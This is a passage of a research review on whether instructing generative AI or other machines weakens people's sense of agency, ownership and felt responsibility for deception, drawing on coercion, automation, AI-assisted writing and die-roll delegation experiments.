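As of February 2026, the economics catalogue EconPapers showed no journal version of the working paper by Bogliacino and colleagues. The study's design also differs from ordinary use of a generator. Trustees chose from a fixed menu instead of writing prompts, so they knew exactly what they were sending, and the model could not add a detail they hadn't requested. No condition offered a menu of promises written by people, so the study cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of having ready-made text. The messages came from the mid-2023 version of ChatGPT, and current models could tailor a far more persuasive message to each reader.

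The researchers also told both players that AI messages were available, whereas the seller's customers receive no such notice. Trustees could expect some suspicion, and the announcement may have made them think harder about what their messages committed them to.

Promises are also unusual statements because the sender can still make them true. A trustee who picked "You have my word on this" from the menu could honour it a moment later by rolling the die, whereas the seller cannot make her imaginary customer exist. People may therefore feel bound by a promise they did not write and still feel little responsibility for a falsehood written for them.

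Finally, the experiment measured what trustees did and what they believed others expected, but it didn't ask how responsible they felt. Trustees who had promised to roll thought trustors expected more of them, and this difference was about the same in both message conditions. That fits the theory that people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone, but it could also reflect a simple preference for keeping one's word.

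*Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025) helps separate conscience from reputation. In its lab experiment, participants could promise to try to split money evenly, £6 each, instead of keeping £10 and leaving their partner nothing. They could choose the split only if they finished a counting task before a timer ran out. Otherwise, a computer picked one of the two splits at random. When the timer could run out at any moment, a partner who got nothing could not tell whether the participant or the computer was responsible, and a significant number of participants broke their promises. But there was no sign that they worked slowly to let the computer decide. They apparently used the computer as an excuse to others, but not to fool themselves. Self-deception would have been difficult, however, because the timer usually ran long enough that participants would have had to dawdle obviously to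 run out of time.

### What the two views predict

Generators may increase deception under either view, so the total amount of deception cannot show which view is correct. The views differ on how the increase would happen, so they predict different results from more specific tests.

| Question | If delegation weakens responsibility | If users still hold themselves responsible |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to people's sense of agency when others command them or a machine acts for them? | It falls, and felt responsibility falls with it. | It may fall, but people who chose freely still feel responsible. |
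| Do people judge that they caused what a generator produced? | They credit much of the outcome to the machine. | They say they caused it, even if they had little control over the details. |
| Do people request more dishonesty from machines? | Yes, especially when they can leave the dishonest part unstated. | No. They make similar requests, and machines carry out more of them. |
| Does felt responsibility explain the dishonesty? | It drops before people cheat, and restoring it reduces cheating. | Cheating rises without such a drop, and the rise shrinks when cost and compliance are equal. |
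| Who produces deceptive content outside the laboratory? | People who would not have deceived anyone unaided join in. | Mostly people who were already willing, now producing more. |
| Which interface designs reduce deception? | Designs that make users state or confirm what they are asking for. | Refusals, higher costs and a greater risk of getting caught. |

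## Coercion, command and automation in experiments on the sense of agency

People may feel less in control of an outcome when someone else tells them what to do or does it for them, or when a machine takes over part of the task. Psychologists have tested all three situations, mostly with key presses, tones and electric shocks. None of the experiments involved a generative model or a lie, but they show whether felt responsibility weakens along with the sense of agency.

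The best-known experiments study people who take orders, like an employee whose manager tells him to fill a product page with generated reviews. They are a poor guide to ordinary users of generators unless the same results hold for people who give orders, like the shampoo seller.

### Following orders

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that most volunteers obeyed an experimenter who told them to give a stranger what seemed to be painful electric shocks. Milgram thought that obedient people hand their agency over to the authority. But anyone who has just hurt a stranger has a motive to deny being in control. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) therefore used temporal binding, which is harder to fake than an answer to a question.

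Sixty women took part in pairs. One member of each pair was the agent and the other the "victim", and they later swapped roles. The agent pressed one of two keys, and a tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later. One key earned the agent 5p and harmed the victim. In some pairs the victim lost 5p, and in others she received a painful shock that made her hand twitch visibly. The other key only produced the tone. After each press, the agent estimated the delay before the tone.

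Agents did this 60 times in each of two main conditions. In the free-choice condition, the experimenter looked away and the agent decided whether to harm the victim. In the coercion condition, the experimenter stood next to the agent and told her which key to press. Two control conditions involved no harm. In one, the agent pressed a key whenever she liked, and in the other, the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down onto the key.

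The real delays averaged 500 milliseconds. Agents estimated them at 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders, so orders roughly halved their underestimate. Their estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those they gave when the experimenter moved their finger. The effect of orders was similar for money and for shocks, and did not depend on whether a particular order was to harm the victim or spare her. It therefore seems to come from taking orders in general rather than from discomfort about a particular result.

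A second experiment, with shocks only and 20 women in the final sample, gave almost the same estimates as the first (366 and 424.5 milliseconds). This time Caspar and colleagues also asked how responsible the agents had felt. The average rating was 87% under free choice, 35% under orders and 18% when the experimenter moved the agent's finger. Participants thus felt more responsible when obeying an order than when they had no control over their own hand, although their time estimates showed no such difference. Caspar and colleagues stress that feeling less agency does not excuse people who obey, because society can still expect them to resist.

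In this design, free choice always came before coercion, and everyone played both roles, so some agents may have been taking revenge. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, removed both problems in an online version with 45 participants. Half of them started with the coerced condition, and all of them took money from a victim who was not a real participant, so nobody had to play that role. Participants estimated the delay at 348 milliseconds when they chose freely and 370 under recorded orders, regardless of which condition came first. The difference of about 21 milliseconds is about a third of the original 67. Akyüz and colleagues did not check whether participants believed the victim was real, and they note that the uncontrolled online setting may have diluted the effect. Participants reported much less autonomy under orders, but Akyüz and colleagues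 did not ask them about responsibility.

Orders can also reduce felt responsibility without changing binding. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) had 25 agents do the shock task in a brain scanner, in a different room from both the experimenter and the victim. On average, agents underestimated the delay by 73 milliseconds when they chose freely and by 74 when they obeyed, but their responsibility ratings were nearly two-thirds lower when they obeyed. Another 25 people did the task outside the scanner, and orders reduced their binding by only 16 milliseconds. Caspar and colleagues suggest that coercion has less effect when the person giving orders is not in the room. Milgram's volunteers, for example, disobeyed much more often when the orders came by telephone.

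Agents in the scanner experiment also differed in how orders affected them. Some kept their usual binding, and they tended to have more activity in a part of the medial frontal cortex that other studies have linked to voluntary action. An employee who generates fake reviews because his manager insists might therefore feel much less responsible than the seller does, but this would vary from person to person.

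### Giving orders

If people who obey lose some of their sense of agency, it might pass to the person giving the orders. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, tested this with groups of three women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In the free-choice condition, the agent decided whether to give a shock and the commander only watched. In the coercion condition, the commander stood next to the agent and decided for her, and both earned 5 cents for every shock. The tone again followed the agent's key press by an average of 500 milliseconds, and the agent and the commander each estimated the delay.

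| Role | Average estimate of the delay | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent following orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander only watching | 475 ms | n/a |

Commanders showed less binding than people who chose and acted for themselves, and no more than when they were just watching. Caspar and colleagues concluded that when one person coerces another, neither feels agency over the result. This conclusion does not seem to extend to felt responsibility. Commanders reported feeling about twice as responsible as the agents who obeyed them, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who chose and acted for themselves.

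Commanders in this experiment only spoke, while agents pressed a key, so the difference in binding could have come from the lack of a physical action. In a second experiment, commanders pressed a key of their own, which displayed the order on the agent's screen, and estimated the delay between their own key press and the tone. This delay included the agent's reaction time, which makes it impossible to compare commanders with agents directly. But Caspar and colleagues could compare commanders across three conditions, and binding did not differ significantly between them. Felt responsibility did:

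- When agents had to obey, commanders rated their responsibility at 90%.
- When the commander's key press had only a random connection to the order that appeared, the rating was 64%.
- When agents were free to ignore the order, it was 42%. Commanders also earned nothing from the shocks in this condition, which may have lowered the rating further.

Of all the conditions in these experiments, the random condition is the most like using an opaque generator, and it gives some support to the worry that unpredictable output makes people feel less responsible. However, chance determined whether the victim got a shock at all, whereas a model asked for a five-star review will almost always produce one, and only the details are unpredictable. If the result carries over, the seller might feel less responsible for invented details, such as the spaniel, than for the existence of the review.

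The low rating when agents could refuse suggests that commanders share responsibility with an agent who has a real choice, as Bartling and Fischbacher's formula implies. Models that sometimes refuse are therefore a harder case than models that always comply. A user could take the model's compliance as a sign that the request was acceptable, but none of these experiments tested this.

The experiments do not show clearly whether giving orders makes people more willing to cause harm. In the first, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents (31.6 out of 60, compared with 29.2). In the second, they ordered fewer than they gave (31.3, compared with 36.3). Victims in the second experiment could not tell whether an agent had chosen to shock them or had followed the commander's order. Caspar and colleagues suspect that this explains the reversal, because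 agents could let the commander take the blame. That would fit Bartling and Fischbacher's finding that people delegated an unfair decision mostly when they could be punished for it.

Commanders may also feel agency over the agent's action but not over its consequences. In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) tested pairs of people. The leader pressed a key whenever they liked, which produced a tone that cued the follower to press another key. Leaders judged both the delay before the tone and the delay before the follower's response to be shorter than followers did. They apparently experienced the follower's response as something they had caused. In a second experiment, the follower's key press produced another tone, and leaders showed no binding for the delay before this second tone.

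By analogy, the seller might feel that she made the model write the text without feeling that she caused its effect on buyers. But the differences between leaders and followers were small, and the second tone came after several intervening events, which could have weakened binding regardless of who caused the tone. The leader's "order" was also just a signal to press a key, which harmed nobody and left the follower nothing to decide.

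### Giving orders to a machine

The closest parallel to prompting is an experiment reported in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), in which 48 people sent orders to either another person or a robot. The recipient then pressed a button that could give a victim a shock. In a third condition, participants passed on the experimenter's orders to a human agent. Caspar and colleagues thought that people might feel more agency when they commanded a robot, because they could not share responsibility with it as they could with a person.

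Binding did not differ between the three conditions, although only 28 participants gave usable time estimates. People who were free to decide ordered almost exactly as many shocks through the robot as through the human (averages of 22.6 and 22.5 out of 60). This is evidence against the idea that a machine makes harm easier than a human intermediary does. Participants' brains also responded more strongly to the outcome when the robot carried out the order. The response seemed to involve areas associated with empathy for pain, so the robot may, if anything, have made the victim's pain harder to ignore.

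Participants never gave the shocks themselves, so this experiment cannot show whether commanding a robot weakens the sense of agency compared with acting directly. The robot's actions were also easy to follow, because it pressed the button that the commander had chosen and a camera showed both the robot and the victim's hand. Users of generative AI choose much less of what the system does, and they usually cannot see the people it helps them deceive.

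### Letting a machine do part of the task

Experiments on automation vary how much the machine decides. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people with no particular flying expertise to steer a simulated aircraft away from other traffic. The computer always detected the danger. Avoiding it then took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. There were four levels of automation:

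1. The participant took all three steps.
2. The computer chose the heading, and the participant set it and pressed the button.
3. The computer chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The computer did everything while the participant watched.

A message reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked came 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the button press (or, at the fourth level, after a signal that the computer had acted). Participants estimated this delay. After every nine trials, they also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With each step the computer took over, the estimates became longer and the ratings lower. Within individuals, the two measures had a strong negative correlation, averaging −0.84, though each correlation used only four points. At the shortest delay, automation did not significantly affect the estimates.

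These results suggest that pressing the final button is not enough to preserve a full sense of agency. At the third level of automation, participants performed the last action themselves but felt that they had caused less than when they chose the heading. This matters for the argument that the seller remains in control because she posts the review herself.

The seller has more control than the participants did, because she chose the aim, whereas Berberian and colleagues gave participants theirs, and she can edit the text or ask for another version. The nearest equivalent would be a pilot who tells the computer where to go, inspects the route it proposes and then approves or changes it, which Berberian and colleagues did not test. They also asked participants only about causing the manoeuvre. Participants who did less of the work were right to rate their causal role lower, but they might still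 have felt fully responsible for approving a heading that led to a collision.

The sense of agency may not decline steadily as a machine gives more help. In another experiment from 2012, 24 people used a mouse to click on one of two targets while an algorithm pulled the cursor towards the nearer one. A tone followed each click after 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay. Negative errors mean they judged the delay to be shorter than it was.

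| Help from the computer | Average error in estimating the delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

The sense of agency, as measured by these estimates, dropped between mild and medium help. It did not differ significantly between no help and mild help, or between medium and high help, even though at the highest level the cursor kept moving after the user had stopped. Participants' comments suggested that they noticed the mild help too. People may therefore feel just as much in control when they know a computer is helping them, as long as the help is mild.

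It is uncertain where that point lies, because the experiment covered only four levels and the overall result was right at the threshold for statistical significance. Mild help from a text generator is also hard to define, though it probably includes correcting the spelling of a review that the seller wrote herself and probably excludes writing the whole review from three words. In the mouse experiment, though, the computer only made it easier to reach a target that the user had already chosen, and the researchers did not ask who was responsible for hitting it.

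### Whether temporal binding measures agency

Most of these experiments assume that people who perceive a shorter delay have a stronger sense of agency. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (2013), a paper for researchers in human-computer interaction, presented it as scientific consensus that binding is a valuable indirect measure of agency. Researchers have since become more cautious about this claim.

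Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, summarises several reasons to doubt that binding measures the sense of agency. Binding also occurs between mechanical causes and their effects, and voluntary movements do not always produce more binding than passive ones. In one experiment, having more options increased binding, while in another, having a choice changed people's ratings of agency but not their binding. A recent model explains binding as an inference, in which people perceive an action and an event as closer together if they think both belong to the same causal sequence. On this account, binding reflects beliefs about causes and timing, and a sense of agency is only one of the things that can affect it.

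The comparator model, which ties agency to successful prediction, implies stronger binding when people know which result is coming. But Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that predicting which effect would follow an action made no difference to binding. This may explain why commanders in the 2018 experiment showed similar binding whether or not their key press determined the order, although their responsibility ratings differed by 26 points. Binding may therefore be the wrong way to test whether a generator's unpredictability weakens the sense of agency.

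The objection about causality weakens some of the experiments more than others. When agents followed orders, they pressed the same keys and heard the same tones after the same delays as when they chose freely. Caspar and colleagues argue that causality and predictability were therefore equal, and that only the freedom to choose differed. An order might also distract or unsettle people, which could affect how they judge time. In the second experiment on commanders, however, agents saw an instruction on the screen in both conditions and still showed less binding when they had to follow it.

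The result for commanders is weaker evidence about the sense of agency. In the first 2018 experiment, the agent's key press caused the tone directly, while the commander's words caused it only through the agent. If binding tracks causality, commanders should have shown less of it however much agency they felt. The same applies to the fully automated flights, where participants did nothing. The other three levels of automation all ended with the same button press, so direct causation cannot explain the differences between them. But participants who had just chosen and set a heading were busier than those who only pressed a button, and being busy can distort people's estimates of time.

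Binding may be least informative when the partner is a computer. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* tested people acting jointly with a human or a computer, and found no compelling evidence of the usual binding effect when comparing conditions. But when the partner was human, people who said they had pressed the button intentionally judged the delay to be shorter than people who said they had not, a relationship that was not found when the partner was a computer. Bergström et al. (2022) raise a similar concern about user interfaces in general, where it is unclear whether objective and subjective measures capture control in the same sense.

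Even a perfect measure of the link between an action and its result would not capture whether people feel that they made the choice themselves, which matters for deception. Toida illustrates this with "forcing", in which a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card or number while the spectator feels that the choice was free. Temporal binding might show whether the spectator feels that turning over the card revealed it, but not whether they feel that they chose it. Toida calls this relationship between a person and their choice "authorship binding", and offers it as a theoretical idea without a new measure or experiment.

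A generator could also steer its user's choices. If the model offers the seller three angles for her review and she picks the one about a dog with an itchy coat, she may feel that the claim was her idea, even though she would never have thought of it. She could then feel more like the author of the lie than her contribution warrants, the opposite of what the delegation argument implies. The comparison with magic is limited because a trick works only if the spectator does not notice the steering, whereas the seller knows that a model wrote the text.

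### From agency to felt responsibility

The experiments on following orders are the best evidence that agency and responsibility can decline together. In the scanner experiment, agents whose responsibility ratings fell furthest under orders also tended to lose more binding. The correlation was modest (0.38), came from 25 people and would not have reached the usual significance threshold on a two-sided test. Since the average rating fell steeply while average binding did not fall, people must have had other reasons for feeling less responsible, most obviously that they knew someone else had made the decision.

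Someone who gives the orders does not have that reason. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on how people interact with AI, cites the 2018 experiments as evidence that ordering someone to do something "inevitably" reduces the sense of responsibility. If responsibility means what commanders reported, this is not true of either experiment, because commanders felt about as responsible as people who acted freely. The results are more consistent with the view that users of generators still hold themselves responsible than with the view that responsibility declines along with agency.

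Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may have known that they should feel responsible and answered accordingly. Their ratings dropped when they had less control, so the ratings were not simply a show of conscience, but a person who wanted to give a respectable answer might also have taken control into account. Commanders were answering questions about a permitted task in a laboratory and had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility. The seller, by contrast, would have a good reason to blame the model if someone asked about her fake review, whether or not she felt responsible.

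## Agency and ownership when people instruct computers and generators

People who order someone else to give a shock tend to report feeling responsible for it, even when their time estimates show little binding. Researchers have since replaced the person taking orders with a computer, and have asked people who write or compose with AI whether the result feels like their own. Participants moved a ghost around a screen, altered pictures, wrote postcards and composed music. These tasks are closer to the shampoo seller's situation than the shock experiments were, but none of them involved deceiving anyone.

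### Specific and general instructions

Pfister and colleagues found that a leader shows binding for a follower's response but not for that response's effect. In October 2026, Didion and colleagues reported two online experiments that used a similar design with a computer as the follower. The computer ran a simple program, not a generative model. It spoke a direction in a synthetic voice, and an object on the screen then moved that way.

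The first experiment had 35 participants after exclusions. In each round, the participant pressed a key, a beep sounded, the computer said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved. In the specific condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the computer repeated their chosen direction. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. In both conditions, participants then estimated one of the three delays, each lasting up to 700 milliseconds.

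Participants showed binding between their own key press and the beep but not between the beep and the voice, and they overestimated the delay between the voice and the square's movement. Choosing the direction did not affect any of these estimates.

Didion and colleagues tried to fix two weaknesses of this design in their second experiment. The beep had come between the instruction and the computer's response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. The second experiment, with 47 participants in the analysis, removed the beep and turned the square into a ghost in a simple game, where moving it left or right won or lost 10 points. Participants who could choose the direction picked the winning one 99% of the time, while those who pressed the space bar left it to chance.

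Without the beep, participants showed binding between their key press and the computer's voice. After adjustment for the length of each delay, they underestimated the delay between the two by an average of 42 milliseconds. They overestimated the delay between the voice and the ghost's movement by 31 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from zero. Again, it made no difference whether they had chosen the direction.

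Didion and colleagues conclude that people have no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome of an instruction. That may be too strong. The adjustment makes errors average roughly zero across all rounds, so if one delay comes out short, the other must come out long. The experiment shows that binding was weaker for the movement than for the voice, but it cannot show that binding was absent. The second delay also began with the computer's voice, so participants were judging the gap between two things the computer did.

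In their considered judgements, however, participants mostly said that they had caused the ghost to move when they had chosen the direction, and that they had not when they had pressed the space bar, whether they won or lost points. The common tendency to take credit for successes and disown failures cannot explain this pattern, because participants did not claim the lucky wins.

Pressing the space bar did cause the ghost to move, and only the direction was random. Participants seem to have answered the question with the direction in mind, because the direction determined their points. If users of generators think the same way, their answers should depend on whether they specified the part that matters. By that standard, the seller did so when she asked for a five-star review.

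The game could not show whether people accept that they caused a bad outcome they chose on purpose, because players almost never steered the ghost towards a loss and Didion and colleagues removed the few rounds in which they did. A user who specifies a deception has chosen a bad outcome for someone else, and may be less ready to accept having caused it than a player is to accept having caused a 10-point win.

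### When the output contains surprises

The image experiment by Didion and colleagues did use a generative model, although its 28 participants clicked on pictures instead of writing prompts. In each of 48 rounds, they saw a generated picture of a lion or a person and clicked where they wanted a point on it, usually near the nose, to move. The researchers had selected the pictures to produce four kinds of result:

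- In realistic images, the same lion or person moved as directed.
- In changed images, the face moved as directed but became a different one, such as a child's instead of an adult's.
- In distorted images, the face was warped but still recognisable.
- In abstract images, only shapes, colours and textures remained.

Participants felt most strongly that they had created the realistic images and least strongly that they had created the abstract ones. Binding, by contrast, was strongest for abstract images and about the same for the other three kinds, although the difference between abstract and realistic images was not statistically significant.

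It seems unlikely that people felt most in control when their lion turned into coloured streaks. Didion and colleagues suggest that the abstract images may have been more arousing or attracted more attention, both of which can affect how people judge time. The ratings make more sense. They fit Wegner's theory, because the realistic images were closest to what participants had in mind. But participants may also have been rating how much the picture had changed, without thinking much about their own part in it.

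The most useful comparison for text generators is between the realistic and changed images, because a changed image did what the user asked but also added something unrequested. Binding did not differ between the two, which Didion and colleagues take as a sign that generators can introduce new elements without disrupting the immediate feeling of agency. With only 28 participants, however, a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Ratings fell when the face changed, so surprises may make users a little less inclined to say they created the result.

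### A partner who could have acted

In both of these studies, the machine carried out the instruction. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, tested whether people feel less in control when a machine could have acted but didn't. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the maximum if the circle turned red first. They played some rounds alone and others with a virtual partner called Bobby, a program shown as a smiling face, which could also stop the circle. Bobby acted in 30% of rounds, and only when the circle was already large.

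When a participant stopped the circle, a tone sounded, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought this gap had lasted, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. Le and colleagues analysed only rounds in which the participant, not Bobby, had stopped the circle. The analysis included 123 participants in the first experiment and 102 in the second. The second experiment also included rounds in which Bobby watched but could not act.

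| | Rated control, first experiment | Rated control, second experiment | Reproduced gap as a share of the real one, first experiment | Reproduced gap as a share of the real one, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 72 | 98% | 89% |
| Bobby watching | n/a | 70 | n/a | 87% |
| Bobby able to act | 63 | 62 | 91% | 84% |

When Bobby could act, participants said they had less control, but they reproduced shorter time gaps. A shorter gap means more binding, which implied a stronger sense of agency. Having Bobby watch made no significant difference to either measure.

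The second experiment gave overwhelming evidence that rated control fell. The evidence that binding rose was weak, even when Le and colleagues combined both experiments. The combined data were only about three times as likely if binding had changed as if it had not. In the second experiment, binding also did not differ significantly between rounds in which Bobby could act and rounds in which he only watched.

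Le and colleagues suggest that having a partner lets people leave the job to someone else, and that choosing to act anyway strengthens binding. But they also suggest that having to think about what the partner might do makes people feel less in control when they reflect on the outcome. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

The fall in rated control somewhat supports the delegation argument. Participants pressed the same key with the same effect, but they rated their control 5 to 10 points lower because a machine might have done it for them. If the seller used an AI agent that sometimes posted reviews on its own, she might feel slightly less in control even of the reviews she posted herself. The effect is modest, though, and does not seem specific to machines. In *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis that reports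 related experiments, participants rated their control lower when they worked with a partner, whether the researchers described the partner as a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

Binding is much less consistent when people work with computers. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people showed no binding when their partner was a computer, even in rounds where they knew they had caused the tone themselves. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, the type of partner had no overall effect on binding. In a third task, a computer partner may have increased it. These mixed results make it hard to predict how prompting a generator would affect binding.

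Ratings are easier to interpret, but people give them only because a researcher asks. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency*, people rarely make explicit judgements of agency outside law courts. The seller could post 50 reviews without asking whether she had caused them. A rating shows what she would conclude if she stopped to think, which may differ from what guides her while she is posting.

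### Ownership and responsibility

Studies of writing and composing with AI usually examine psychological ownership. *Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026) connects it to responsibility. In the experiment, 138 people did a writing task either on their own or with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT models. Those who used the assistant felt that they had less control, had put less of themselves into the text and knew it less well, and that it reflected them less. They also reported less ownership and less responsibility, and the lower ownership statistically accounted for the lower responsibility.

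Rose and colleagues compared working with AI to working alone, unlike Nyilasy and colleagues in their lending study. Their result suggests that people feel somewhat less responsible when they work with an AI system than when they work alone, even if working with a human colleague would reduce that feeling more.

*Delegated Minds* is some of the most direct evidence that generators weaken felt responsibility. It is weaker evidence about why, because Rose and colleagues randomly assigned people to use the assistant but did not randomly vary how much ownership they felt. Feeling responsible for an ordinary piece of writing may also differ from feeling responsible for misleading someone with it. A person who had little to do with the wording of a message can reasonably feel less responsible for its style and still accept full responsibility for sending it.

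The amount of help AI gives also affects users' sense of ownership. In *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation*, He (2026) gave 162 students 20 minutes to compose a 30-second piece on a cyberpunk theme. Half had at least six years of formal musical training, and the rest had two years or less. With low automation, the AI suggested chords or short continuations and the student did the rest. With medium automation, it supplied phrases and rhythms for the student to rework. With high automation, it generated the whole piece from a prompt, and the student could make at most one small edit. Students then rated their effort, their ownership of the piece and their sense of agency on seven-point scales.

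| Automation | Effort (novices / trained) | Ownership (novices / trained) | Sense of agency (novices / trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.70 / 4.96 | 4.92 / 5.23 | 4.96 / 5.18 |
| Medium | 4.31 / 4.38 | 4.57 / 4.71 | 4.48 / 4.63 |
| High | 3.98 / 3.28 | 4.03 / 3.82 | 3.92 / 3.45 |

All three ratings fell as the AI did more, and they fell furthest among trained musicians, presumably because more of their skill went unused. Novices who did little more than prompt the system still gave ratings close to the middle of the scale, so they had not disowned the result. *Between the Spark and the System* also reports an online experiment in which 400 people felt more ownership of creative work when an AI system supported them than when it automated the task.

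He argues that automation reduces effort, which reduces ownership, which reduces the sense of agency. Rose and colleagues reverse the last two steps, treating a sense of control as one source of ownership. Students in the music study answered every question after they had finished, so their answers cannot show which feeling came first. He also did not ask them about responsibility.

### Signing work that feels like someone else's

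People do not always admit in public that a text does not feel like theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards to a friend, as if they were visiting New York, and upload them to a website. Participants wrote one themselves. For the others, they edited up to 30 words of a GPT-3 text, chose one of three texts, or accepted the text they were given.

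Participants tended to say the three AI-generated postcards should belong to the AI. But when they filled in the author field on the website, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI for any given postcard. Most of the others gave only their own name. One said the AI was "really just a tool" for saying what the writer wanted to say. Another thought people would be offended to learn the sender could not be bothered to write.

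Participants felt more in control when they edited a text than when they chose or accepted one, but editing did not significantly increase their sense of ownership. The study had only 30 participants, so it could have missed a small increase, and people who felt more in control did tend to feel more ownership. If the seller changes a few words before posting her review, she may feel more in control of it without regarding it as her own writing.

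In a second experiment, 96 people received two AI-generated postcards. They thought an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other. This time, they chose the authors from a list that included the ghostwriter. They credited the AI 74% of the time and Sasha 82%. They also felt slightly more ownership of the text when they believed an AI had written it. As in the lending study, people seem to attribute less to a machine than to a person.

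The share of people who credited the AI rose from about 20% in the first experiment, which used an open field, to 74% in the second, which used a list. Draxler and colleagues think the list caused the rise by reminding people that they could name the AI. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the list may not explain the whole rise. Still, the result suggests that many people who left the AI out of the open field were not determined to hide it.

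A name on a text is therefore poor evidence of how its user feels about it. Someone may sign a generated text out of habit, or because the form has a space for a name, and still feel that it belongs to the AI. The seller, by contrast, signs her reviews with an invented name and wants nobody to know she was involved. Her silence would be equally poor evidence of whether she feels responsible.

Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, found that people's willingness to disclose their use of AI had little to do with whether they felt they owned the work. They asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. The survey was exploratory, with 52 complete responses, mostly from highly educated people who used AI heavily.

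Respondents tended to disown work when they had only approved what the AI produced. One said they had been "in the loop" but not "in charge". Respondents were more likely to feel ownership when they had led the work, rewritten it or rejected bad versions. They could also feel ownership of work they might not have managed alone. For the task they felt they owned, 42% said they could definitely have done it without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Some of the projects people cared about most, such as illustrating a children's book, had been beyond their own abilities.

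Reading and approving the review may therefore not be enough to make the seller feel that it is hers; understanding it may also matter. One respondent who had generated computer code without really understanding it did not feel responsible for it, even though they might have to fix it later. A seller can understand every word of a dog shampoo review, so she would find it harder to use that excuse than someone who generates a technical report would.

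### Vague and detailed prompts

Suppose the seller types "help this listing sell" and the model writes a testimonial. The studies suggest she would feel fairly detached from it. She did not choose what the model produced, much like the players who pressed the space bar, and she put in about as little effort as the students whose AI composed the whole piece. If Rose and colleagues' results extend to her, she would also feel less responsible for the testimonial than if she had written it herself.

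Suppose she asks for "a review by a spaniel owner whose dog stopped itching within a week", rejects two drafts and corrects the third. She has specified the outcome and worked for it, so she should be more willing to say she caused it and more likely to feel it is hers. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) supports the prediction about ownership, since people who wrote longer prompts for short stories felt more ownership, up to a point. There is less reason to expect her immediate feeling of agency to differ, because choosing the direction did not affect binding in the game.

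The researchers decided how much each participant could specify, whereas the seller decides for herself and can keep her prompt vague to avoid thinking about the lie. Among real users, short prompts might therefore go with low felt responsibility even if they don't cause it, because people who want to feel less responsible choose them.

What the seller specifies in a prompt may affect her felt responsibility more than how much she types. A detailed prompt can still be vague about the dishonest part. "Eighty words, cheerful, mention the lavender scent" sets the length, tone and one detail, but leaves it to the model whether the text is written as if by a customer. The seller might feel that she chose the tone but not the invented customer. Her original request for a five-star review was short but explicit about the lie.

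Feeling that a text is one's own is different from feeling guilty about it. People in these studies had nothing to be ashamed of, so they could enjoy feeling that a postcard or a piece of music was theirs. A seller who spends half an hour perfecting a fake review from an imaginary spaniel owner might feel that the review is entirely her own work and be proud of it. She might then be more willing to post it than a seller who typed four words and barely looked at the result.

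## Whether people request more dishonesty through machines

Köbis and colleagues gave their participants a reason to lie by paying them more for a false report than for a true one. People who composed music or steered a ghost around a screen had no such reason. Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. They studied both how much dishonesty people request from machines and how much of it the machines carry out.

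### Four ways to report a die roll

In the first study, 597 people watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60. The sums are tiny, but behaviour in die-roll tasks predicts fare dodging and deceptive sales practices outside the laboratory. Participants probably cheated less than they would have with a real die rolled in private, because they knew the computer had a record of the rolls.

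Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to report die rolls themselves or to have a simple program report them. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Condition | What the participant did | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Reported each roll | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose what the program should report for each of the six possible rolls | All six rules matched | About 75% |
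| Training data | Picked one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from | The set with accurate reports | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The setting at the "accuracy" end | About 15% |

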